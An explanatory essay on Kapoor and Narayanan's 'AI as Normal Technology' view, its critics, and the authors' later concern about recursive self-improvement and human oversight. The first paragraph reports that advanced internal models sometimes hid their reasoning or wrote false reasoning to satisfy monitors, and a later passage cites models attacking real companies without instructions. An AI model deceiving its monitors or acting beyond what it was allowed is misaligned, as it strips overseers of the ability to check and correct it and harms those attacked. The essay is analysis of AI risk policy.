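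Kapoor and Narayanan call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model from the inside and use other AI systems to detect deception. For several years, developers have also had models write out their reasoning so that people or other programs could check it. But Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If those accounts are accurate, this check is becoming less reliable and the engineering problem is getting harder, although developers can still look inside the models.

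Alexander's group also objects to classing catastrophic misalignment as "speculative" in contrast to nuclear war. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 per cent, and a quarter put it above 40 per cent. The group compares dismissing speculative risks to the reasoning of some people in early March 2020, who thought that COVID-19 would probably not become a global disaster because most alarming forecasts fail. "Dismissing" is too strong, because Kapoor and Narayanan propose policies for uncertain dangers. But under their own definition, a risk is speculative only while research might still show that it is zero. Evidence that models attack real companies without instructions makes a risk of zero less likely, even though such attacks are not a catastrophe.

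### How the authors now qualify the view

In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan thought the AI community was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and they confined their concession about it to a footnote in the guide. They also wrote there that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale". They regard their view as a connected account of how technology affects society, so if one part failed, the others could fail too.

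Narayanan opened his July 2026 keynote in Seoul with the condition from the footnote. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he first argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take self-improvement seriously, although he was not very worried about it. He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected future jobs to be radically different, and ended by describing people and AI achieving "co-superintelligence".

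The second of these arguments is easier to defend than the first. If a laboratory automated all its research, plumbers and nurses would still go to work the next morning. But a discontinuity could matter a great deal without immediately putting anyone out of work, for instance by giving one company much more capable systems than any government has.

In September, Narayanan went further and wrote that people don't have to check every task as long as the whole process gives them enough opportunities to step in. If it does, he thought, more capable AI need not be bad for safety. But "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, "is where this balance of agency can break". He called regulating it more important and more practical than limiting computing power. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do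 it safely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise accepts that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

This is the biggest change in position since the 2025 essay. "AI as Normal Technology" argued that policy should concentrate on deployment and that the speed of development mattered much less. A rule against closing the loop would apply to development inside the laboratory, before there was a product to deploy. It is consistent with the essay's aim of keeping people in control but hard to reconcile with the fourth assumption.

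In November, Kapoor and colleagues placed their view on a chart with two axes. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics are in the corner for people who take only the potential seriously, because both groups expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner for people who take both seriously.

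They keep the second assumption and describe alignment as one of many defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. They have also put recursive self-improvement first on their research agenda, and plan to repeat their tests of open-ended AI research regularly as models improve.

These statements make the view more accurate but less informative as a forecast. A government can learn little from a prediction that holds barring a discontinuity unless it knows how likely the discontinuity is. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent over the next decade can plan for slow change and take some precautions, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent should plan for both slow change and a discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a figure, and they distrust such estimates on principle, so a government would have to rely on the early warnings from their tests instead.

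Those tests can use only the models that companies make available. If a loop of self-improvement begins, it will probably begin with an unreleased model and a company's private methods. METR had more access than most outsiders when it estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. But Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.
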